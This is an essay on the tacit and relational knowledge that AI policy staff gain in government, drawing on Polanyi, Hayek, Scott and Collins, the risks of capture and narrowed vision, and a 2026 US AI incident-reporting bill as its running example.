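# What AI policy practitioners learn on the job: tacit and relational knowledge, and the risks of capture and narrowed vision

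## The claim, the people it concerns and the two risks

AI policy is the set of laws, agency rules and company commitments that govern how people build and use artificial intelligence. Desk researchers study it from published material such as bills, hearings and company documents. Practitioners, or insiders, work in the legislatures, agencies, ministerial offices and AI companies that make the policy. Semi-insiders have no such job but work mainly through regular private contact with people who do. Practitioners often say that the job taught them things no amount of reading would have. The risk is that it also changes their judgement. An insider may come to serve the interests that surround the office, or may stop considering anything that current politics rules out.

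### An incident-reporting rule, seen from the desk

In early December 2026, could the US Congress still pass a rule by the end of the year that requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents to the government?

A desk researcher can learn a lot about this in an afternoon. The text of the House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, is public. It would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model trying to evade human oversight or the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The department would have 48 hours to pass reports of imminent danger to leaders in Congress. It could fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, counting each day of a continuing violation separately. In return, with narrow exceptions, nobody could use a report as evidence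 against the company that filed it. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking service, lists a single Republican sponsor and a referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The FRONTIER Act, a much larger bill, addresses the same subject. Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the sponsors' side, describes a new under secretary of commerce who would receive incident reports and license outside auditors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page names five sponsors from both parties. The reporting deadline fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a design for an incident reporting system and explains why the existing public databases of AI incidents would serve a government poorly.

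The bills' progress is also partly public. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Meanwhile, senators were negotiating in private over whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers take reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Two weeks later, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar said the talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz expected no committee vote before the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The Democrats then won both chambers, and on December 4 *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (Associated Press,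 2026) described them as thinking that the growth of AI demands action once they take over.

A careful reader would conclude from this that a statute is unlikely this year. Few working weeks remain, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January.

To learn more, the reader would have to ask someone. Did Cruz and Klobuchar disagree over a few clauses or over the whole idea? Would party leaders let a short reporting bill be added to one of the large year-end bills that Congress has to pass, a common way for small measures to become law? Would the incoming majority rather wait a month and write its own? The White House's new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Three federal agencies followed with voluntary practices (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of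 AI Governance*). A few dozen people probably know whether the president's staff regard this as a first step toward a statute or a substitute for one.

### The claim, weak and strong

Those questions fall under three heads, and together they make up the claim that practitioners learn what desk researchers cannot.

One is what is politically feasible. Feasibility here means the chance that a government would adopt a proposal and carry it out if someone seriously pursued it. A bill that is unlikely to pass this year because nobody powerful backs it may still be feasible. Moran made a judgement of this sort when he split incident reporting from the larger framework. According to a Reuters report relayed by PYMNTS, he believed a standalone bill had better prospects of bipartisan support and would move faster.

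Practitioners also learn who decides what a bill says. The names on the bill are a poor guide. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the June draft behind the FRONTIER Act, are prominent on the relevant subcommittee, but neither holds a leadership role on the full committee, as noted in *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The people who settle a text may not even be members of Congress. *Building a 21st Century Congress*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, draws on the views of more than 140 staff, former members, scientists, lobbyists and others. It describes committee staff as evaluators of technical information, connectors to outside experts and decision-makers on legislation.

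The last is how officials think: what they fear, whom they trust and which arguments they have heard too often. Some of this is easy to write down. For example, current and former staffers told the Belfer Center's researchers that the best outside material was short, timely and fitted to its reader. It is harder to write down knowledge about individuals, such as that a particular staff director stops listening at the word "licensing".

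The claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, insiders learn these things sooner and with less effort, but an outsider can catch up by patiently calling people. In the strong version, outsiders cannot learn them at all, because the knowledge comes only from doing the work. The best theoretical support for the strong version is the sociologist Harry Collins's distinction between what people happen not to write down and what one can pick up only by living in a group. Much practical advice depends on which version is right. A research group can hire a former staffer for a few hours a month if the weak version is right, but somebody in the group has to go and do the job if the strong one is.

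The reporting rule mostly fits the weak version. The substance of the Senate talks was private until the press reported it. Reuters learned it from a Senate aide, who was an insider, and a lobbyist, who was a semi-insider. The desk researcher only learned it later, but a few weeks can be all the time a negotiation allows. The reasons for the deadlock are harder to find in published sources, which gives the strong version some support.

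Some of what looks like hidden knowledge, though, is not known to anyone. In November Senator John Hickenlooper wrote an open letter to the two rivals for Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen. He called for the next leader to have a "day-one plan" for AI regulation and floated a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) describes Van Hollen's response, a plan for a joint committee of both chambers. Hickenlooper's letter was a political move as well as an inquiry, but it strongly suggests that the Senate did not yet know who would be in charge of AI in 2027.

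### The posts

In Congress, personal staff work for one member. They brief, draft and meet lobbyists, usually on several subjects. Committee staff work for the chair or the senior member of the minority, cover fewer subjects in more depth, and steer a bill through markup, the session in which a committee amends it and votes. Parliamentary staff elsewhere do similar work under other titles. Individual members have researchers, committees have clerks and specialists, and in the European Parliament assistants and group advisers prepare amendments.

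White House offices coordinate the agencies and draft executive orders. Their staff can move quickly and need no floor vote. Hoefer reports that in October the Super Intelligence Force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design the process by which AI companies flag incidents to federal officials. Anyone following only the congressional committees would have missed that decision.

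In continental Europe, a ministerial cabinet is the small team of advisers that a minister or European commissioner personally chooses. Its members decide much of what the minister reads and negotiate with other ministers' cabinets before a proposal becomes public. Special advisers are the nearest British equivalent.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the duties that the EU's AI Act places on general-purpose models. It employs technical specialists as well as lawyers and career officials. Government institutes, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Under the June draft, CAISI would have received the accident reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Federal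 AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that CAISI existed only by a secretary's decision at the time, and that a House committee had just advanced a bill to put it into law.

Company policy teams lobby, answer consultations and brief officials. At frontier companies, they may also contribute to the firm's published safety commitments, so they see policy from the side that has to comply with it.

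### Ways in, and the shortage behind them

People usually enter a congressional office as unpaid interns, and the strong ones become junior employees and then rise. According to the Belfer Center report, people with doctorates do not want to take this path. Fellowships exist largely to offer another way in. TechCongress puts technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in Congress and federal agencies. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has sent scientists to Washington since the 1970s. The Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, run by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, instead trains mid-career people who already work in Congress or the administration. Some critics object to the tech industry's links with such programmes. Britain's science and technology department runs year-long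 fellowships that bring people from industry into the public sector, and the AI Security Institute can pay above the usual civil service limits.

Demand for these people is high. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI in 2026. Samuel Hammond, who directs AI policy at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the same publication that staff come to him with little more to go on than "my boss wants to do something on AI". Congress once had a body for this, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it created in 1972. The office produced about 750 reports under a politically balanced board of a dozen legislators. Congress defunded it in 1995, when it cost $22 million a year.

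The partial successor is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency. Transformer reports that the team grew from 49 people to more than 100. Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, give fuller figures in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023): 49 staff in 2019, 129 in 2022 and 157 by August 2023. Before that growth, GAO as a whole lost nearly 35% of its staff between 1994 and 2015, and the House science committee lost nearly 45% between 1994 and 2016. Only 2% of congressional staff have doctorates. Kornberg and Kinsella also cite a 2016 survey in which 81% of senior staffers called access to good nonpartisan expertise very important, but 24% were very satisfied with what they had.

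These figures measure what insiders lack, not what they learn on the job. A machine-learning engineer who arrives on a fellowship brings technical knowledge and, if the claim is right, leaves with political knowledge. The shortage also matters here because an office that cannot check a technical statement has to rely on someone else's judgement, and many of the people who could provide it work for AI companies. According to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million on lobbying last year, Google spent $16.5 million and Meta spent $26 million, though much of Google's and Meta's spending will have gone on subjects other than AI.

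### Capture and narrowed vision

Capture occurs when policy, or the people who make it, turn toward a special interest and away from the public interest. In material capture, the special interest has something to give, such as campaign money, a research grant or a later job. The revolving door, in which staff move between government and the industries it regulates, raises suspicion of material capture whether or not anyone has made an offer.

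In informational capture, officials depend on an industry for their facts and so come to see the problem as the industry presents it, even if they receive no gifts. Between 2005 and 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on a "virtual fence" of sensors and cameras that Boeing built for the border and that did not work properly. There were signs of trouble by 2007, yet it appears that nobody raised them in oversight, and Congress evidently relied on the company's testimony that the technology was proven. Kornberg and Kinsella rightly present this as a case of missing expertise. It also shows that a supplier's account can go unchallenged when nobody hearing it knows enough to doubt it.

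Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and social ties. An official comes to admire people in the industry, wants their good opinion, and finds their critics a little unserious. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a network for senior policymakers that offers dinners and trips to San Francisco. Settings like these can help officials build working relationships of trust with particular people. They could also lead to cultural capture, though nothing in the public account of the programme suggests that this has happened.

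Narrowed vision occurs when a person stops considering options because the people around them treat those options as unrealistic. It differs from the Overton window, which is the range of proposals a person can voice in politics at a given time without losing standing. An aide may keep quiet about an idea for years and still think about it, but if they stop thinking about it, they will be unprepared when the window shifts to include it. For example, Hickenlooper's November letter proposed that the Senate consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems autonomously build better AI systems. An aide who had dropped that idea because no colleague ever raised it would have had nothing ready when the senator sent his letter.

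Two invented people who work on the reporting rule show that either risk can occur without the other. The first is a committee aide whose vision has narrowed, although no one has captured her. She has no friends in the industry, distrusts every number the companies send her and would turn down a job with any of them. She spends her days on whether the deadline should be 72 hours or seven days, and whether the fine should be capped at $1 million or $2 million. If asked about requiring a licence to train the largest models, she would say that nobody is talking about that, and she has not thought about it for a year. The second is an official who has been captured but still sees a wide range of policies. He hopes to join an AI company. He can discuss licences, treaties, a new agency or a federal override of state law at length, and he ranks every one of them by what it would do for his future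 employer.

Either of them might tell a visiting researcher that a proposal "will never pass". A third official who is well informed and correct might say the same, and an outsider would find it very hard to tell the three apart.

### What the evidence could show

We can use theory to judge whether the strong version of the claim makes sense, because it explains why some knowledge would be hard to write down, but not to measure how much of that knowledge a given job involves. First-person accounts show what practitioners believe they learned, though people tend to value what took them years to learn. Ethnographers who watch officials at work can notice habits that the officials would never think to mention, but they usually see only a few offices, and seldom ones that deal with AI.

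Surveys and forecasting tests can check whether insiders are right more often. For example, a researcher could ask staffers and desk researchers in September whether an incident-reporting bill will become law by December, then score the answers in January. Career and lobbying records can help show what employers and clients pay for. If a former aide's value collapses when the old boss leaves office, clients were paying more for the contact than for an understanding of how the institution works. Studies of influence can test whether money, jobs or friendships shift what people support, provided they can separate people who changed their views from people who were hired for views they already held. The most direct evidence of narrowed vision comes from options that insiders dismissed but that later became law, though a fair assessment must also count the dismissed options that failed.

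## Why some policy knowledge stays unwritten

People can ride a bicycle or swim without being able to say how they keep their balance or stay afloat. In *Tacit Knowing*, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962) used these examples to argue that we know some things we cannot put into words. He later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell" and added the example of a familiar face, which most people recognise without knowing how. A committee aide who senses that a bill will fail before anyone has said so may be similarly unable to explain how they know.

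Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, asks whether the slogan means that we can never put the knowledge into words, or only that we cannot do it all at once. The strong and weak versions of the practitioners' claim differ in much the same way. On the weak version, an aide who cannot explain on the spot why the chair will oppose a bill might manage it in an hour with a patient questioner.

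### Local facts and practical skill

The economist Friedrich Hayek was interested in knowledge that people could easily put into words. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), an essay against central planning, he argued that an economy depends on knowledge of particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent by knowing of openings that will soon be gone. Many people each hold a little of this knowledge, and much of it goes out of date before a planner could collect it. Hayek's answer was the price system, which lets people respond to a shortage of tin without knowing what caused it. Whether a particular senator would accept a 72-hour reporting deadline in exchange for a lower fine is also knowledge of time and place, but Congress has no equivalent of prices to convey it. Anyone who wants to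 know has to ask, and may have to ask again the next week because the answer can change.

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical know-how that people gain from long experience of one setting. For example, a captain who has crossed an ocean hands the ship over to a local pilot at the harbour mouth, because the pilot knows that harbour. Scott also describes how Parisian taxi drivers protest by obeying every article of the traffic code, which brings the streets to a halt. The code works on ordinary days only because drivers know when to ignore it. Legislative staff probably have similar knowledge of their own published procedures. However, much of Scott's book concerns farmers and city-dwellers whose know-how officials overlooked, with bad results. A Senate aide may be in the same position as those officials, with plenty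 of metis about the Senate but none about how an AI company trains and tests a model.

### Collins's three kinds

Harry Collins came to the subject of tacit knowledge in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. In a passage that the business blog Commoncog reproduces in *The Three Kinds of Tacit Knowledge*, Collins says that nobody succeeded by working only from written sources, although some papers even gave manufacturers' part numbers. Everyone who copied the laser had learned something crucial from personal contact.

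In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by what stops people from spelling it out. The holder of relational tacit knowledge could usually put it into words, but whether they do depends on their relationship with the other party. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, describes it as tacit "for no deep reason".

Somatic tacit knowledge stays unspoken because of the limits of the human body and brain. Polanyi wrote down a rule for balancing on a bicycle, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance, but no rider can apply it fast enough. Collins thinks a cyclist on a small asteroid probably could, because with almost no gravity the bicycle would topple very slowly. Policy work depends little on this kind of knowledge.

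Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Cycling in traffic requires it, unlike simply balancing on a bicycle, because the rider has to know how to catch a driver's eye at a junction, and the right way to do that in Amsterdam may be wrong in Beijing. Collins claims that nobody can write such knowledge down by any means we can now foresee, though he does not claim to have proved that nobody ever could.

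### Five reasons for leaving things unsaid

Collins gives five reasons why relational knowledge stays unspoken, and each has a counterpart in policy work.

Some knowledge stays unwritten because people conceal it. One laser scientist told Collins that they always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, so visitors who did not know what to ask missed important details.

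The US government's control of access to advanced AI models in 2026 shows concealment on a larger scale. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026), the order instructed the national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, and then a framework through which developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to halt foreign use of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw both models, its most advanced, until July 1. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treats the directive as further evidence that the country needs a more stable regulatory system. OpenAI then limited the first release of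 GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In mid-October, Conner still listed three open questions: which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

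A researcher who relied on the text of the order would have misjudged the policy, and a company lawyer with a copy of the framework would have known better. But the framework is a written document that the administration could publish at any time. Outsiders could also see the general pattern without it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a June 26 post from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), says that events proved its author right to read the order as involuntary licensing when Trump signed it. The Brennan Center (2026) suggested in mid-June that the "chaotic" ban might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. Many insiders were probably no better informed than the public, since a job in a member's office or at an AI company does not by itself give access to a classified benchmark.

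There may also have been less to conceal than it seemed. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes company-by-company interventions without clear rules. If officials were deciding each case as it came up, there was no general rule for an insider to know in June.

Other knowledge is easier to show than to describe. Collins's example is a piece of apparatus that a learner needs to walk around, ask about and perhaps take apart. The policy equivalent could be a one-page memo. A new fellow learns what a usable memo looks like by reading a dozen that the chief of staff accepted and a few that were returned with many corrections. A desk researcher could learn the same thing if someone sent them the same memos.

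Some knowledge would take too much work to write out. Collins describes an old warehouseman who cannot list his stock but can find any part a customer describes. His employer could replace him with numbered racks and a catalogue, but may find it cheaper to keep him. Similarly, when a long-serving committee clerk remembers which office objected to which definition in every earlier technology bill, nobody writes the objections down because colleagues can ask the clerk.

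People also leave out things they assume everyone knows, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". It usually ends with someone saying they hadn't realised the other person didn't know. Suppose a researcher proposes to fund an incident-reporting office with a small tax on AI developers. Any House staffer could explain that a tax brings in the Ways and Means Committee, which handles revenue, and so adds another chair who can hold up the bill. But the staffer might not think to mention this, and the researcher has no reason to ask.

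Finally, people may not recognise what they know. The laser builder Bob Harrison knew that certain electrical leads had to be "short", and made them short by his own standards, but his laser would not work. Physicists later worked out why the length mattered and put the limit at eight inches. Before that, builders who copied a working design got the length right without knowing it was important. Similarly, a legislative office might have a good record because its lawyer always calls the agency's lawyers before drafting anything. If everyone there thinks of the call as a courtesy, they won't mention it when interviewed about the office's success.

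Collins concludes that people can make any single piece of relational knowledge explicit, but never all of it at once, because there will always be secrets, wrong guesses about what others know, and things that nobody has noticed yet. A desk researcher will therefore always be missing something, but could in principle learn any particular item, since someone can leak the framework, send the memos or mention the tax committee. The strong version of the practitioners' claim therefore has to rest on collective knowledge.

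### What only membership could teach

Collins starts the argument for collective knowledge from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's point that rules do not contain the rules for applying them. The rule "Do not walk too close to others in the street" is useless to someone who does not know what counts as too close, which varies with the street, the hour and the crowd. More rules could cover those variations, but they would need interpreting too.

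"Never surprise the chair" is a rule of this sort. A visitor can write it down on the first day, but if the chair hears of an amendment from a reporter an hour before the staff memo arrives, whether that counts as a surprise depends on the chair, the subject and how the last such episode went. Staff who work together come to agree on cases like this without discussing them. If Collins is right, an outsider could read every memo the office ever produced and still get new cases wrong.

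Collective knowledge also fades. Collins notes that people hardly ever lose the ability to balance on a bicycle, while native speakers' command of their language declines once they lose contact with others who speak it. A former staffer's sense of what the Senate will tolerate should fade in the same way, and quickly after an election that changes who runs the chamber.

The theory also suggests how the same experience could both inform people and narrow their vision. Collins says a dancer must have lived among other people to tell which new steps count as improvisation and which as foolish or ugly. A policy office teaches its members a similar sense of which proposals are serious. That sense is useful because the people they work with share it and will act on it. But it could also lead an aide to find a proposal to license large models slightly embarrassing without ever having heard an argument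 against it.

Practitioners' accounts cannot establish how much of their knowledge is collective. Collins points out that all three kinds of tacit knowledge feel alike to the person learning them and are usually learned together. Close contact also speeds up the learning of explicit facts, so learning something in person doesn't show what kind of knowledge it is. Some former officials say that they had to be there to learn what they did. Dean Ball's account of working on AI policy in the White House is among the best known. These accounts are good evidence of how the officials learned, but not of whether they could have learned the same things another way.

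Researchers have tried to sort real cases by Collins's kinds of tacit knowledge. The case closest to policy work is a Chinese government programme to make cities absorb rainwater. For *Tacit knowledge in water management*, Yao and Bell (2022) interviewed 38 people from universities, government, companies and professional bodies who had worked on the programme, and coded their answers by kind. In 21 interviews people stressed that the knowledge depended on its context, and in 25 they described information as unevenly spread between the top and the bottom. Yao and Bell discuss both under collective knowledge. But the uneven spread of information looks relational by Collins's test, since a superior who has information could pass it down. One company employee's complaint that it was unclear who was leading the project also looks relational.

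*A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* describes earlier work in which Henry filmed doctors and patients during routine visits and then asked them about the recordings. Most of what they brought up was relational, meaning they had simply failed to notice it at the time. The method favours that result, because people can only comment on what they can put into words. But the work does show that a recording and some questions can bring out much that experienced people had never said. Committee staff would probably respond the same way, though few would agree to be filmed.

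### Objections to the division

Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, objects that relational knowledge is not tacit for anyone, because the person who has it knows it explicitly and the other person simply doesn't know it. This seems right about secrets, but less so about habits that nobody has recognised. Zwart (2013), in *Collins's taxonomy of tacit knowledge*, sensibly suggests always saying for whom the knowledge is tacit and when. The testing framework was explicit in August for the officials who wrote it and unavailable to nearly everyone else. If Taber is right, much of what people take for insiders' wisdom is ordinary information that insiders have not shared, and that favours the weak version of the claim.

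Taber also doubts that collective knowledge has to stay tacit. If people can pick up the cues that guide their behavior, somebody could in principle identify those cues and program them into a machine. AI progress since Collins wrote has strengthened this objection. Language models have learned many social conventions, largely from text, without anyone writing them out as rules. But they learned from an enormous amount of text, and very little of what a committee's staff say to one another in private is written down.

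Turner (2013) argues in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* that Collins confuses "collective" with "social". In Turner's view, the evidence shows that people learn from interaction, but not that a group possesses something further that its members share. Each staffer has a separate set of habits, acquired from particular people. It would follow that two aides in one office may have learned different lessons, and that a semi-insider who talks to enough of the right people might learn as much as either of them without holding a post.

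Thornton objects instead that Collins confuses knowledge with the task it is used for. Collins treats cycling as less tacit because a robot could do it by formula, but the robot doesn't change how a human rider knows how to ride. Likewise, a statistical model that predicted committee votes as well as a veteran whip would not capture what the whip knows, although a desk researcher who wanted only the prediction might not care.

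People can also benefit from calling their knowledge tacit. Lynch (2013), in *At the margins of tacit knowledge*, argues that people use the blurred line between tacit and explicit knowledge strategically, for instance to protect their professional autonomy. A former official who sells advice does better if clients believe that nobody could write it down. The belief may still be true, but the seller's interest in it is a reason to ask for examples.

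Of these objections, Turner's weakens the strong version most. Policy work probably does involve some judgements that nobody could reduce to a manual, but it is much less clear that a person has to work on the inside to acquire them.

### What "feasible" means

Political feasibility is the judgement that insiders most often claim to make better than outsiders. Giandomenico Majone's *On the Notion of Political Feasibility* (1975) defines a policy as feasible if it violates none of the constraints set by political resources, institutions and who must gain or lose. This definition is useful because others can ask anyone who calls a proposal infeasible which constraint it breaks, and then check the answer.

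Arnold Meltsner's *Political Feasibility and Policy Analysis* (1972) lists what an analyst would need to find out: who the actors are, what they want and believe, what resources they have, where they make the decision and what they might trade. Most of this is relational knowledge. A diligent outsider could fill in much of the list by telephone, though some entries would soon be out of date.

*Political Feasibility: A Conceptual Exploration* (2012), by the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith, separates hard constraints from soft ones. Hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and nature, rule an outcome out. Soft constraints, such as institutions, economic conditions and culture, only make it less likely, and people can change them over time. Where only soft constraints apply, an outcome is more or less feasible depending on how likely the people concerned are to succeed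 if they try. On this view too, a bill without a powerful backer may still be feasible.

Nearly everything insiders call "infeasible" is a soft constraint that depends heavily on who is in office. According to Axios, the Trump administration had made opposition to AI regulation central to its policy and rescinded Biden-era requirements. In early spring 2026, an official could reasonably have said that this government would never hold back an American company's model, but by mid-June it had held one back. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act's prospects could change over the winter even if its text stays the same, because different people will run the committees in January.

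Feasibility also depends on what people have tried. People in the stalled talks between Senators Cruz and Klobuchar learned which demands the other side would refuse. The export-control directive showed officials that they could use existing powers to stop a model's release, which probably made the next request easier. When nobody has seriously pursued a proposal, insiders have to extrapolate from ones that seem similar. We should therefore expect their advantage to be largest on small variations of familiar bills and smallest on new ideas.

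### What an insider's advice is worth

Some invented numbers show how much the quality of this judgement matters. Suppose an advocacy group can pursue only one of two proposals. Proposal A, a licence for training the largest models, would be worth 120 if it became law. The group thinks this proposal has either a 2% or an 18% chance of passing, and considers the two equally likely. Proposal B, a modest reporting rule, would be worth 20 and has a 50% chance of passing.

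Without advice, the group should treat A as having a chance of 0.10, the average of the two. A then has an expected value of 12 and B has 10, so the group pursues A.

An accurate insider can tell the group which chance is correct. If it is 0.18, the group pursues A and expects 21.6. If it is 0.02, A would bring only 2.4, so the group switches to B and expects 10. The average of 21.6 and 10 is 15.8, which is 3.8 more than the 12 the group would expect from A without the advice.

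Now suppose the insider's vision has narrowed, and they wrongly call A hopeless in half the cases where its chance is really 0.18. The group then pursues A only a quarter of the time, and the group's expected value falls to 12.9. If the insider always calls A hopeless and the group believes them, it falls to 10.

| Insider's advice | What the group pursues | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | 12 |
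| Accurate | A if its chance is 0.18, otherwise B | 15.8 |
| Wrongly calls A hopeless in half the cases where its chance is 0.18 | A a quarter of the time, otherwise B | 12.9 |
| Always calls A hopeless, and the group believes it | B | 10 |
| Always calls A hopeless, and the group knows of the bias | A | 12 |

With these numbers, the group does better following a flawed insider's advice than ignoring it, unless the insider misses more than about 65% of the cases in which A has a real chance. A group does worse if it believes an insider who always says no. If it knows the insider always says no, it can ignore the advice and keep its 12. If it can't tell whether the insider is accurate or always says no, it should follow the advice only if it puts the chance of an accurate insider above about 35%. The arithmetic is the same whether the insider dismisses A because of capture or narrowed vision.

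Track records help less than one might expect. Someone who always predicts that A will fail will be right in 90% of attempts, and in 82% even when A has the higher chance of success, so they will look like an expert. If the group believes the prediction and drops A, nobody finds out whether the advice was wrong.

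## What AI policy staff in government say they learned

Four people who worked on AI policy in or close to government have described what the work taught them. Dean Ball spent four months of 2025 as a senior adviser on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). He led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published that July with more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies. Serena Booth, a computer scientist, worked for the Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee between 2023 and 2025. Kiri Wagstaff, who had spent almost two decades at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, advised Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, in 2023 and 2024. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who co-founded the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), works with ministerial cabinets in Paris and with international bodies.

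None of these accounts comes from a government testing institute or the EU AI Office. Staff there test models and supervise companies, so what they learn may differ from what people who negotiate texts learn.

Some of what they learned may be tacit knowledge, and some may be a contact they gained rather than knowledge. Some may be written down where they had not looked, so a desk researcher could read it without changing jobs.

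### Who decides

In an exit interview, Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball said he had expected rank to matter and assumed he would need a promotion to "special assistant to the president". He found that nobody cared about titles below the small top tier of assistants to the president. It mattered more who was in the room and who knew that a decision was coming.

OSTP has little formal power. Ball wrote in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in September 2025 that it can advise agencies but not give them orders. His influence came partly from the president's order to write the plan and partly from "holding the pen". Agencies sent in conflicting comments, and the person who kept the draft decided which to accept.

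Ball spoke to former OSTP staff from every administration since Bill Clinton's second term, and they consistently told him that titles mattered little. Tom Kalil, OSTP's second in command under Barack Obama, kept a list of principles on an office whiteboard that included "Own the paper". Ball could learn these lessons by asking former staff, and now anyone can read them.

Other things Ball learned are harder to find out. He told Statecraft that officials sometimes classify a policy process to keep people out of it. If the meeting is top secret and held in a secure room, an agency with few cleared staff may not be able to attend. An outsider who assumed that every agency with a stake in the subject took part would then be wrong. This is the sort of concealment that Collins describes, and Ball made the general practice public in a few sentences, without naming any cases.

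Knowledge of who decides can also go out of date quickly. Former staff advised Ball to befriend his counterparts at the National Security Council (NSC), which had run most of the important policy processes under Joe Biden. He says this served him well for about a month. Then Marco Rubio, who headed the NSC, reorganised it, and much of its technology work passed to OSTP, where Ball took on anything related to AI. He thinks the change made OSTP stronger inside the White House but weaker in its dealings with the departments, because it had lost a powerful ally.

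In *The invisible side of AI governance* (2026), Segerie argues that perhaps three or four people in an executive branch matter for AI, and that they all know one another. In France, he would rather brief them than brief large numbers of legislators, as the British campaign group ControlAI does. He reasons that the EU's AI Act has already settled much of the legislation and that the French constitution gives the president unusual power. With three times the staff, he would assign about a third of them to parliament.

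His companion essay, *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, focuses on a much larger group, the roughly 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will determine how much political will exists. The two figures are compatible, since a handful of advisers can settle a government's position this month while the larger group influences what any government is willing to attempt. But hearing that "only four people matter" is not much use to a researcher who doesn't know which decision they matter for.

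A colleague could pass on the names of those four people in one sentence, but getting them to read a memo takes contacts. Segerie accepts that this access is fragile and will probably disappear on election day. The former adviser then still knows how a cabinet works but has to build new contacts within it.

### What is feasible

Ball wrote a first draft of the Action Plan in about two weeks, and says in Hyperdimensional that writing was by far the easiest part. The hard part was clearance, getting each agency to approve the text, by a fixed deadline. In another exit interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, he estimated that the late April draft was already two-thirds to three-quarters of what came out in July. He compared that draft to a blurry picture, which the agencies' comments brought into focus over another two and a half months.

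According to the essay, the White House staffer running such a process first identifies every agency with a stake in the policy, which is not trivial, and finds someone in each who is willing to help. The staffer then works out what that person, their team and their agency want, and where those aims conflict with everyone else's. Next, the staffer negotiates privately to settle the main points. By the time everyone meets, they should have only implementation details left to discuss.

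Ball called his first interagency meeting a "disaster", and a more experienced colleague from the West Wing had to save it. By the second or third, he was learning how to handle them. After the fourth, a veteran staffer congratulated him.

This is the best candidate for tacit knowledge in the four accounts, because Ball says the process is easy to summarise and yet he failed at it. He does not say whether he knew the summary before that first meeting. If he did, knowing the steps was not enough, but otherwise an hour with a predecessor might have spared him the failure. He also needed only about four meetings to become good at it, much less than the long immersion that collective knowledge is supposed to require. Some of that improvement may have come from knowing more of the people at the table, as he presumably did by the fourth meeting.

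OSTP used the normal process for the executive orders that accompanied the plan. For the plan itself, Ball told Statecraft, he ran something more like 20 to 40 small processes in parallel. Each agency received only the passages that concerned it, though an agency named in one of five related bullet points saw all five. Ball wanted to avoid leaks and stray comments from career staff he did not know. The other White House offices saw the whole plan about a month ahead, but the agencies saw it only at the last minute. Until then, an agency official whom people outside government would have taken for an insider might have negotiated one paragraph for weeks without being able to describe the rest of the plan.

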